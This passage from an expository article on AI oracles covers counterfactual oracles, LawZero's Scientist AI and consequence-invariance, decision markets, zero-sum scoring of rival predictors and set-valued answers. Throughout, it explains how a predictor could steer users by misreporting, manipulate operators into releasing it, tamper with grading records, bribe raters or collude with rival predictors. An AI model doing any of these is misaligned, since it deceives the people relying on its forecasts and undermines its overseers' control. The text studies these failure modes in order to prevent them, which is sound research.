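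Steering depositors is very different from steering one's own paragraph. Training could reward a model for influencing people only if the training included their reactions to the model's answers. Human feedback includes one such reaction, because a rater reads the answer before grading it. Krueger and colleagues point out that whenever training uses such feedback, one way to improve performance is to make people easier to satisfy by changing what they prefer.

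*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* applies the tests of Krueger and colleagues to language models. Its discussion raises a difficulty that didn't arise with the tiny models. A language model may know the prisoner's dilemma from its training text, and may cooperate because the characters it is imitating would. That would look like a failure of myopia even if training had never rewarded the model for influencing its future. One suggestion was to set the test in an invented language so unlike ordinary text that the model couldn't rely on imitation. Another was to look for a behaviour that persists across a surprisingly wide range of prompts.

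Forecasting contests create a related incentive that is easy to identify, though nobody is sure whether models act on it. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election with even odds, and each will resolve "yes" if the Republicans win. Honest forecasters answer 0.5 to every question and have a squared loss of 0.25. A forecaster that answers 1 to every question has an expected loss of 0.5, twice as high, but it beats all the honest ones half the time. If a developer keeps only the winner, the contest rewards gambling, even though the forecasts have no effect on the election.

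*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites evidence from Sempere and Lawsen that this problem appears in human forecasting contests. In mid-2025, it was unclear whether language models gamble in the same way, partly because their answers to related questions were too inconsistent to amount to a strategy. Later models may be more consistent. A model would need the same consistency to steer events through many separate forecasts.

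## Oracles trained without feedback from their own answers

Developers could remove an oracle's incentive to influence outcomes by grading it only on events that its answers did not affect. But people consult an oracle to use its answers, and using an answer often affects the event it predicts.

A 2017 proposal is to hide some of an oracle's answers at random and train it only on the cases where the answer was hidden. LawZero, an organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of records and using separate code to decide what to release.

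### Hiding answers at random

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Its oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping its operators' control, and could give at least one answer that would lead the operators to release it. If the operators always shut the oracle down before reading its answers, it would gain nothing from manipulating them, but it would also be useless.

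Their solution is the *counterfactual oracle*, which developers train to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bank, the procedure each month would be:

1. The oracle computes an answer and stores it where nobody can see it.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with a chance of, say, 1 in 100.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see whether there is a run, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule, and uses the grade for training.
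4. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer and publish it.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is the score. Only hidden months can earn a reward, and in those months the answer can't affect the depositors. The oracle therefore scores best by reporting the probability of a run in a hidden month, which is 0.15. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because anyone who reads it does so after the reward has been set to zero.

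Publishing a forecast of 0.15 raises the risk to 0.1875, so the forecast is too low by 0.0375. More training won't correct this, because the oracle never trains on months when depositors read its answer.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the counterfactual oracle as a graph of causes and effects. For an ordinary forecaster that publishes its answers while training, a path runs from the answer through people's reactions to the outcome, and then to the reward. A counterfactual oracle's graph has no such path, because its reward depends on a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer.

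Armstrong later showed that a plain sequence predictor can do the same job without a reward function. Whenever the operators hide a prediction, they add a special symbol, e, to the history the predictor sees. To get a new forecast, they ask what would come next if the history ended in e, even if they intend to publish the answer.

The operators can also ask without the e and compare the two forecasts. For the bank, a good predictor would give 0.15 with the symbol and the self-consistent 0.20 without it, which would show the operators that publishing the forecast raises the risk slightly. With the more nervous depositors, for whom the risk is 0.1 + 0.8q, the forecasts would be 0.1 and 0.5, a much clearer warning. However, to make the forecast without the e, the predictor probably has to learn from months in which people read its answers, which brings back some of the feedback that the design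 is meant to avoid.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the training procedure on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's prediction, the companies earned profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was public, a company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6.

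The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company's identity, and it trained only on cases where its forecast was hidden. Its squared error fell to zero on those cases, but not on cases where the forecast was published. Once the network has learned all 26 profits from the hidden cases, every company with a published forecast earns 30 percent more than predicted, which gives a mean squared error of about 19.

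A self-consistent forecast for the company in the example would have been 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. The experiment shows that the oracle learns the hidden profits rather than the self-consistent forecasts. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a manipulative system, because such a small network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

### When the unread world is the right one

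Although people often want to know what will happen after they read a forecast, it is sometimes more useful to know what would happen if nobody read it. For example, a school deciding whom to tutor needs to know which students would fail without help. A counterfactual oracle keeps learning this, unlike the retrained model in the earlier example, because it trains only on students whose forecasts the school never saw. The drawback is that those students don't get the help that a forecast would have prompted.

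Ignoring how people react to a forecast can also prevent a harmful spiral. In the example of the nervous depositors, repeated retraining raised both the forecast and the risk to 0.5, but a counterfactual oracle keeps announcing 0.1, and the risk stays at 0.18. Its forecast is 0.08 too low, but far fewer banks get into trouble. A regulator who needs to know how many runs to prepare for would still have to correct the forecast.

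The automated system must also be able to grade the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if doctors test the treatment when they can't see the oracle's answer.

For questions that don't meet this condition, they suggest a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. For instance, it could pick a research project. The operators would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. This oracle does get feedback from its own answers, so it may favour answers that make themselves true. The short list limits the harm it can do but doesn't remove this incentive.

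### Few hidden cases, and leaks

Hiding 1 forecast in 100 for a group of 1,000 similar banks would give ten training cases a month. To estimate a risk of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.01, the oracle would need about 1,275 cases, which would take more than ten years to collect. Developers could speed this up by training on old records first and using the hidden cases only to keep up with changes. They could also hide more forecasts, but then the oracle would be less useful.

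If the operators chose which answers to hide, they would probably choose unimportant ones, and the oracle would not be trained on the questions that matter most. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes choosing the training cases at random after the system has answered, so that the system can't tell which answers will be used for training. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who wrote it, argued that a system that does well on the training cases must also do well on the rest.

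This guarantee is about averages, so it is weak for rare questions. If one forecast in 10,000 concerns a panic at a very large bank, and the operators hide one forecast in 100, only one forecast in a million will be a training case about such a panic.

Operators may also undo the hiding. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that operators will want answers to all their questions, so when the system hides an answer, they may rephrase the question and ask again. If they publish the second answer, depositors react to it, and the supposedly hidden case now reflects the oracle's influence. If this happened in half of the hidden months, ordinary training would move the bank forecast from 0.15 to about 0.171. If it happened in all of them, the forecast would reach 0.20, the same as with no hiding.

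### Oracles that learn from one another

The same problem can arise between organisations. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle trains on cases where nobody saw its own answer, but people usually saw the other oracle's answer.

Suppose two newspapers each publish an oracle's forecast of the risk at the bank, and depositors react to either forecast as strongly as they would to a single oracle's. When the first newspaper hides its forecast, depositors still read the second, so the first oracle learns to forecast 0.15 plus a quarter of the second oracle's forecast. The second oracle learns the same rule with the roles swapped, and both end up forecasting 0.20.

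This is fairly harmless, but the result could be much worse with the depositors who ignore forecasts below 0.3 and panic at high ones. A single counterfactual oracle would announce 0.1, and that forecast would be correct. If two oracles both started at 0.6, training would move them to 0.7 and then 0.9, and nine out of ten banks would suffer a run each month, even though neither oracle had ever trained on the effects of its own answers.

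The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random draw to decide when to hide their forecasts. If each instead used its own 1-in-100 draw, they would both hide their forecasts only once in 10,000 months on average. But competitors may not want to coordinate, and a human analyst who usually gives the same number as the oracles would cause the same problem.

Rubi and Johannes also consider training an oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would still want forecasts, so they would probably build another oracle. In a world where nobody can build an oracle, the loop disappears, but that world may be too different from ours for forecasts about it to be useful. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world either, since there are no real cases from it to train on. A commenter suggested a world where oracles exist but nobody can read their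 answers, so people would at least have no reason to build a second one.

A more practical option is for the oracle to predict what would happen if a much simpler oracle answered in its place. If the simple oracle always announced a risk of 0.15, the resulting risk would be 0.1875, so the real oracle would forecast 0.1875. Publishing that forecast would raise the risk to 0.1969. The forecast would be off by less than 0.01, and the real oracle would never have to predict its own answer.

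In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed building the imaginary world directly. A machine-learning system learns a model of the real world, its designers alter the model, and the system works out its answer in the altered version. For the bank, the designers would remove the announcement's effect on the depositors from the model. They wouldn't need to hide any answers, but the learned model would have to represent that effect correctly.

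### What old records leave open

Training an oracle entirely on records from before it existed may seem simpler, since nobody has to hide anything. Everitt and colleagues assume that an oracle trained this way will keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even after people start using them.

Rubi and Johannes argue that training doesn't determine whether a model learns to predict what will actually happen or what would happen if nobody read its answer. Either way, the model predicts 0.15 for every bank in the old records. After release, a model that learned the first rule predicts 0.20, while one that learned the second still predicts 0.15. With the depositors who panic at high forecasts, a model that predicts what will actually happen could output either 0.1 or 0.9, and its training doesn't determine which.

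Training on hidden cases distinguishes between these rules. Even in a hidden month, the evidence available to the oracle suggests that people will read its answer, because they do so 99 percent of the time. A model that predicted the actual world would therefore announce about 0.199. It would then be graded on a month with a risk of 0.15, and training would push its answer down. Old records can't provide this correction, because they contain no months in which the evidence suggested that people would read the model's answer.

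But even hidden cases leave some differences untested. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, initially argued that an oracle couldn't cheat if a simple, secure program compared its answers with the outcomes. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable enough system might be able to tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a system to do this. Dai concluded that one model might optimize for accurate predictions and another for a low recorded error, and that the two would behave identically until tampering became possible. Telling them apart would require a way to examine their internal workings.

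Dai also described a problem that can arise without tampering by the oracle. An oracle learns to predict what the grading records will show. If it expects a hostile AI to take control of those records, its most accurate answer is whatever that AI will enter. Publishing this answer might help the AI take control.

### Separating claims from facts

LawZero proposes to avoid such problems in its Scientist AI system by controlling what the predictor learns from as well as how it is graded. LawZero calls the predictor "disinterested", meaning that its training gives it no incentive to influence what happens after it answers.

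A language model trained on ordinary text learns to continue whatever people have written, including lies, sales pitches and threats. Bengio and colleagues would first convert the text into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the director of a failing bank tells a reporter that the bank is sound, the record would be "The director told the reporter on Monday that the bank was sound", which is true even though the bank is failing.

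The predictor must then work out which claims are true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for each record, and must always include the claim itself. For the director's remark, it would propose "the bank is sound" and perhaps "the director wants to prevent a run", and the predictor would estimate how likely each is. If the director repeats the claim a hundred times, this may only strengthen the evidence that the director wants people to believe it.

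This separation should also make the predictor less likely to imitate people's goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites Anthropic's finding that training a model on text about undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way. A predictor that treats such text as evidence about the people who wrote it may avoid this. However, outside science and mathematics, most records will be communication acts, so the predictor will rarely see the claims in them confirmed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must still test whether it can learn to judge if such claims are true.

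The predictor is trained to match a *Bayesian posterior*. The designers start with a *prior*, which gives every possible causal explanation of the world some probability and favours shorter ones. The posterior is those probabilities updated on the fixed dataset. Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the predictor's answers match the posterior exactly.

### Released answers as interventions

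Unlike a counterfactual oracle, Scientist AI should also be able to predict what will happen when people read its answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues treated a model's own choices. A predictor that has learned the reaction function correctly will estimate that the probability of a run would be 0.30 if the system announced 0.6.

The code around the predictor can use such answers to look for a self-consistent forecast, which for the bank is 0.20. (If there are several, the code has to choose one by some other rule.)

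During training, the predictor would answer such questions for many possible announcements without feedback on the effects of its real answers. Fornasiere and colleagues trace this approach to Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, and say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem. Fixed records may lack the necessary evidence, as in the example of the newspaper that always used the same formula.

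### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariant* training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause, or what someone expects them to cause. A developer therefore may not release several versions and keep the one that proves most accurate, although this is an obvious way to choose between forecasting products. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers.

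Developers may train a later predictor on a dataset that includes the effects of released answers. One version's answers can then influence the next, but only as evidence about how the world works. If the dataset also includes the announcements, it could help the later predictor learn how depositors react.

The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures. A relabelling, written σ, must leave the past unchanged and must replace every event with one that has the same prior probability. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, for example, σ could swap heads and tails. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

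Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x),

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when told x. For the coin, this means that it must give heads and tails the same probability.

The Bayesian posterior has this property, because the relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data. A partly trained predictor usually doesn't, since it may overestimate heads by mistake, so the requirement applies to the training process. The loss must be the same for Q and for its relabelled version, σQ. Training must also be as likely to turn Q into another predictor Q′ as it is to turn σQ into σQ′. Training that rewarded a predictor for making the coin land heads would fail this test, because the relabelled predictor, which makes it land tails, would get no reward.

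Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. A predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any number it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true chance. The predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. All its forecasts would be correct, so a test of accuracy would not reveal a problem.

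Assuming the prior treats left and right alike, this predictor is not consequence-invariant. Swapping left and right turns position 3 into position −3, so a step right at 3 must be as likely as a step left at −3. But the steering predictor gives a probability of 3/4 for the step right at 3 and 1/4 for the step left at −3.

The protection has gaps. A predictor that steers the marker to 0 passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The bank is also a harder case, because a run is less likely than no run, so relabelling can't simply swap them. Bengio and colleagues add that it would be difficult to confirm from a system's outputs that its training met the definition, and that exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain requirement still needs to be worked out.

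### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training doesn't reward influence, it might produce a harmful predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. They assume the code around the predictor includes a *guardrail*, which withholds answers that seem too risky.

The designers first specify a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. The guardrail compares the two probabilities using their *log-odds*, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by at least a fixed amount, α, the guardrail withholds the answer.

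Suppose H is a run on the bank. Announcing a forecast of 0.20 raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.20. The log-odds rise by 0.35, from −1.73 to −1.39, so a guardrail with α = 0.3 would withhold the forecast.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it could let dangerous answers through if the predictor underestimates harm. A predictor is *dangerous* if its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior determines the size of this increase, so mistakes in the posterior can affect which predictors count as dangerous.

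Now group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers initialise the predictor at random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every band, so it can't be higher across all the bands together. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band (R), and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common (C), the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. But if C is a billion, the bound is 1 and doesn't limit the risk.

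The argument therefore depends on R and C both being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss the danger in 100 conversation turns with each of them. If 1 percent of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make them all is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

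This number makes the danger look much more remote than the argument justifies, although the paper offers it only as an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A predictor that wrongly treated the chatbot's style of conversation as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one error. Neural networks generalise from one case to similar ones, so their mistakes often come in groups. The paper's appendix acknowledges a related problem, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the mistakes they need have little effect on the training loss.

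The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training rewards. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, but researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

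The bound also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, from deliberate misuse, or from a prior or dataset that someone designed to cause harm. It excludes harm from interactions between several predictors too, such as the runs caused by the two newspapers' oracles.

### What the surrounding code must decide

The designers of the code that releases the answers have to make many of the hardest decisions. They have to define the harmful event and decide how much risk to accept, what the system should do when no self-consistent forecast exists, and whether saying nothing is safe. Silence about a possible bank run may keep depositors calm, but people could die if the system withholds a storm warning. Bengio and colleagues require these rules to be explicit and open to audit, so that people can inspect any goals in the system.

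Answers that each pass the guardrail can still add up to a large risk. If α is 0.3, the guardrail will pass an answer that raises the log-odds of a bank run by 0.29. Ten such answers about the same bank could raise the risk from 15 percent to 76 percent. The paper simply assumes that a system using the exact posterior would stay within the overall limit, and suggests that designers might give it a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

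Much of the predictor also remains to be built. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into claims and facts but gives no complete method. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

An earlier forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argued that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. Other critics worry that it will arrive too late, because leading AI companies are advancing quickly and their models are expensive to match. The design makes catching up harder because developers must start from a randomly initialised network instead of an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would train an existing model further on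 the converted records with the new loss and see whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately.

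## Oracles that account for how people respond

A central bank deciding whether to lend to a troubled bank needs to know the risk of a run if it lends and the risk if it doesn't. A counterfactual oracle gives only the risk of a run if nobody reads its forecast. An oracle that made a *conditional prediction* for each possible action could give both risks.

If the central bank is the only reader, a forecast can affect the outcome only through what the bank does. Conditional predictions take the bank's action as given, and once that action is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. But the oracle can still influence which action the bank takes, and doing so may improve its score.

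### Misreporting the action nobody takes

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm demonstrated the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), with an example that Hudson retells. A user has two possible actions. The first leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. A predictor that knows this reports a probability for each action, and the user takes the one that looks better. The predictor then receives a log score for its forecast about that action. (The log score is the log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.)

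If the predictor is honest, the user takes the first action, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the predictor reports 0.2 for the first action and the truth for the second, the user takes the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie scores better because the second action's outcome is easier to predict. It also halves the user's chance of a good outcome, and nobody will discover the lie because the user never tries the first action.

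Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule can prevent this if the user always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so developers can use it without deciding which outcomes are good.

In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. If the oracle makes a single forecast, the best-scoring one is exactly 70 percent, which is just too low to trigger the care. If it makes a forecast for each option, it can correctly report 90 percent without extra care and falsely report 95 percent with it. The unit then withholds the care, and 90 percent of these patients die instead of 20 percent. The oracle's expected squared loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported both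 risks accurately.

Developers could give up symmetry and reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that this can lead a predictor to reveal the best action. But someone then has to rate the outcome, and Hudson points out in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the same research, that a predictor could get a high rating by bribing or threatening the rater.

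### Taking every action some of the time

The incentive to steer also appears in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast what would happen under each action, and the market pays them for improving on the previous forecast for the action taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two software developers. The market forecast gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert who believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can make that happen by raising A's forecast to 70 percent and pushing B's below it. The expert gains by steering the manager towards the action whose existing forecast is least accurate, whether or not its outcome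 is predictable.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the decision-maker to choose partly at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the user in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A forecast about the unlikely action is scored only a tenth of the time, but its score is then multiplied by ten. The expected total is therefore the sum of the ordinary expected scores for both actions, whatever the probabilities of choosing them. Honest forecasts have an expected total of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for the first action lowers the total to −1.479, because steering the user no longer makes up for the error.

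They also proved that a scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every expert only if the user has some chance of taking each action. If the user never takes a certain action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report, so honesty can't be uniquely best for both.

This remedy is expensive when some actions are rare. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken, its score is multiplied by 1,000, and the possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. If the most a decision-maker could owe for forecasts about an action is $10 before scaling, a decision-maker with a $1,000 budget must take that action at least 1 percent of the time.

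The decision-maker must also carry out a bad action when the random draw selects it. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who wants the faster developer. A hospital would have to withhold life-saving care at random. An oracle that expected the hospital to ignore the draw would again have a reason to misreport.

### Scoring predictors against one another

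Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each one relative to the others. With n predictors, the expected score of predictor i is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, q),

where the sum covers all the other predictors. Here pᵢ is the predictor's forecast for the action taken, q is the true distribution of outcomes for that action, and s is the expected score under an ordinary symmetric proper scoring rule. With two predictors, each one's score is simply its own ordinary score minus its rival's. The scores always add up to zero.

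A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so for any given action it still does best by reporting the truth. It gains nothing by steering the user towards a more or less predictable action, because both predictors' ordinary scores rise or fall equally and the changes cancel.

The user also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor in Othman and Sandholm's example reports 0.2 for the first action, while the other is honest. The user believes the honest forecast of 0.5 and takes the first action, and the dishonest predictor scores −0.916 + 0.693 = −0.223. If both report 0.2, the user takes the second action and both score zero. But either could then gain 0.223 by reporting 0.5 instead, because the user would take the first action and the rival's forecast would score worse.

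Exaggeration fails too. If both predictors report 0.6 for the second action, the user takes it, but either predictor could do better by reporting the correct 0.25, because the user would still believe the other one and make the same choice. Hudson proved that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the user takes the best action, and every forecast for that action is correct.

A user might reasonably object to ignoring the less favourable forecast. With two predictors, using the average forecast also works for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more, a single honest predictor may not be able to move the average enough to correct an error the others share.

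Forecasts for actions not taken still aren't scored, so predictors have no reason to make them either accurate or inaccurate. A very inaccurate forecast is risky for a predictor, because a rival could make that action look attractive, get the user to take it, and win by being more accurate. A user who wants reliable forecasts for several actions can choose at random among those that seem acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the user to risk taking a terrible action.

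The list of actions also has to be detailed. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for predictions about several restaurants but doesn't say which dish they would order at each. An oracle could still persuade them to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this but might produce thousands of options. Hudson showed that the user can divide the options in half, ask for predictions about choosing from each half, and repeat this with the better half. For 1,000 options, this takes about ten comparisons.

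### What the predictors must have in common

All these results assume that the predictors have the same beliefs. Suppose one predictor in Othman and Sandholm's example knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both actions, and the user goes by the average of the two predictors' reports. The ignorant predictor's ordinary score is −0.693 whatever the user does. If the informed predictor is honest, the user takes the first action and both predictors score zero. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first action, the averages are 0.35 and 0.375, so the user takes the second action and the informed predictor scores 0.131, which restores the original incentive to misreport in full.

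Using two copies of one model would give the predictors the same knowledge, but the method then requires each copy to treat the other's answer as fixed. If a model reasons that its copy will give the same answer it does, it will expect to score zero for any answer and have no reason to be honest. Hudson suggests training models to consider only what their own answer causes, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to ensure this.

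Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work for predictors with private information, and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the user's choice of action reveals something about the other predictors' reports. A predictor therefore does best by forecasting what will happen given that the user chose the action, which may differ from its belief about the action's effects. Letting predictors revise their forecasts over several rounds might make their beliefs converge, but they might also mislead one another in the early rounds to gain an advantage later.

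Collusion is another weak point. Two predictors can't both gain points by working together, but if they shared some other goal, both could report 0.2 for the first action and still score zero. The method also assumes that predictors do nothing except predict. In a comment on Hudson's longer account, a reader imagines an election in which everyone else expects Bob to become president, but one predictor bribes him to drop out and then bets on Alice. The bribe makes that predictor's forecast right and its rivals' wrong, so competition gives predictors more reason to exert this kind of influence.

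### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the method in the simulation described earlier, in which a model could lower its loss by steering a user towards predictable actions. The simulation had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. In one version of zero-sum training, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of a network) produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

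With either version of zero-sum scoring, the model's accuracy over all eight actions and the user's results both kept improving, unlike under ordinary scoring. The differences were statistically significant.

Hudson then took a model that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of retraining it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the path through the user's choice. This makes sense because the two forecasts get the same score, so neither gains from changing the user's choice. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely than blocking the path did, and left the user better off, but its advantage over the identical copies was not statistically significant. Dropout may help because, when the forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one benefits if the user takes the action it describes.

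The experiment supports the theorem only indirectly. The theorem's main advantage is that the user can always take the best action, but the simulated user gave every action some chance while favouring those that looked better, so forecasts for all of them counted. The results hardly changed when the user considered only actions that looked better than average, or when Hudson used squared loss. The models were also too simple to collude or to reason about their copies. A developer who trains by gradient descent can simply block the path through people's decisions if they know where it lies. Zero-sum scoring would be more useful for a system that deliberately searches for the best-scoring answer, but the experiment didn't include such a system.

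### When everyone reads the forecast

Conditional predictions work less well for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, because thousands of depositors respond to it and nobody can list every combination of actions they might take. Competition between predictors can still help. In a variant from Hudson's longer account, one predictor publishes its forecast, and a second sees that forecast, then makes its own and keeps it hidden until the outcome is known.

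With the original bank, a single oracle minimizes its squared loss by announcing a risk of 0.05. A hidden rival would see the announcement, report the resulting risk of 0.1625, and win by 0.0127. The published forecast avoids losing only if it is self-consistent, which here means 0.20.

For the depositors who ignore low forecasts and panic at high ones, however, forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, and both predictors score zero with any of the three. Competition removes the predictors' reason to prefer one, but one of them still has to be published, and that choice determines how many banks suffer a run.

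### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes to remove this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. In the paper's main example, a startup's founder asks how likely it is to succeed. The founder and the investors will read the answer, which will affect how hard people work and how much money comes in. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make the announced probability correct, but 0.8 is unstable because a slightly lower announcement would push the actual probability below the announced one.

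An oracle that picks one of these numbers determines what happens to the company, but the question includes no criterion for choosing among them. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers.

The oracle could list all three numbers, but the list might not be correct once people read it. In Heitzig's worked version of the example, a wide range of possibilities unsettles the founder and moves the chance of success towards 0.4, which is what it would be if the oracle said nothing. After reading the list, the founder would succeed with a probability of about 0.41, which isn't one of the three numbers.

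It is not enough for the announced set to contain the probability that results from announcing it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both pass this test, and they don't overlap, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stronger condition takes account of readers who accept only part of the answer. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C, with f(∅) standing for the baseline when it refuses to answer. A set C is *strongly self-consistent* if

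C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities, C. C must contain every probability that could result from people adopting some part C′ of the answer, and no others. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition, called the *least fixed point*.

### Building the smallest set

The smallest set can be built by starting with an empty set and adding each number it must contain. Suppose that depositors at the original bank react to the highest number in any set the oracle announces. The set must contain the baseline, 0.15, because depositors might ignore the announcement. They might also believe the 0.15, which would raise the risk to 0.1875, so the set must contain that number too. Repeating this step adds the rest of the sequence that repeated retraining produced.

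The numbers in the list approach 0.20 but never reach it. Readers who took the whole list seriously would react to its upper limit, and their reaction would make the risk exactly 0.20, so the construction has to add that limit to the list too.

Every number was forced by the ones before it, so every strongly self-consistent answer that includes its limits must contain them all, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose. Enlarging a set can only add to the ways people might read it, so a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest answer exists, even if the reaction isn't continuous. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below one half, no single number is correct, but an oracle that reports ranges would answer "anything from 0 to 1".

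The smallest set can be awkward to use. In the startup example, it contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The construction starts at the baseline of 0.4, and announcing 0.4 lowers the chance of success to 0.31, from which it continues to fall towards 0.1. The set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so the founder would never learn that announcing 0.9 would have been correct.

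Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that starts from the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the startup, it gives the full range from 0.10 to 0.90, which includes the good outcome but may be too wide to be useful to the founder. The oracle has no discretion in either version, but its designers must choose between them.

### The interval from baseline to equilibrium

The gaps disappear if the oracle is restricted to reporting intervals. Heitzig gives a simple formula for the smallest such answer when two conditions hold. First, a higher announcement must never lower the true probability. Second, the reaction to an announced range must stay between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it. The unsettled founder violates this second condition, called *no-overshoot*.

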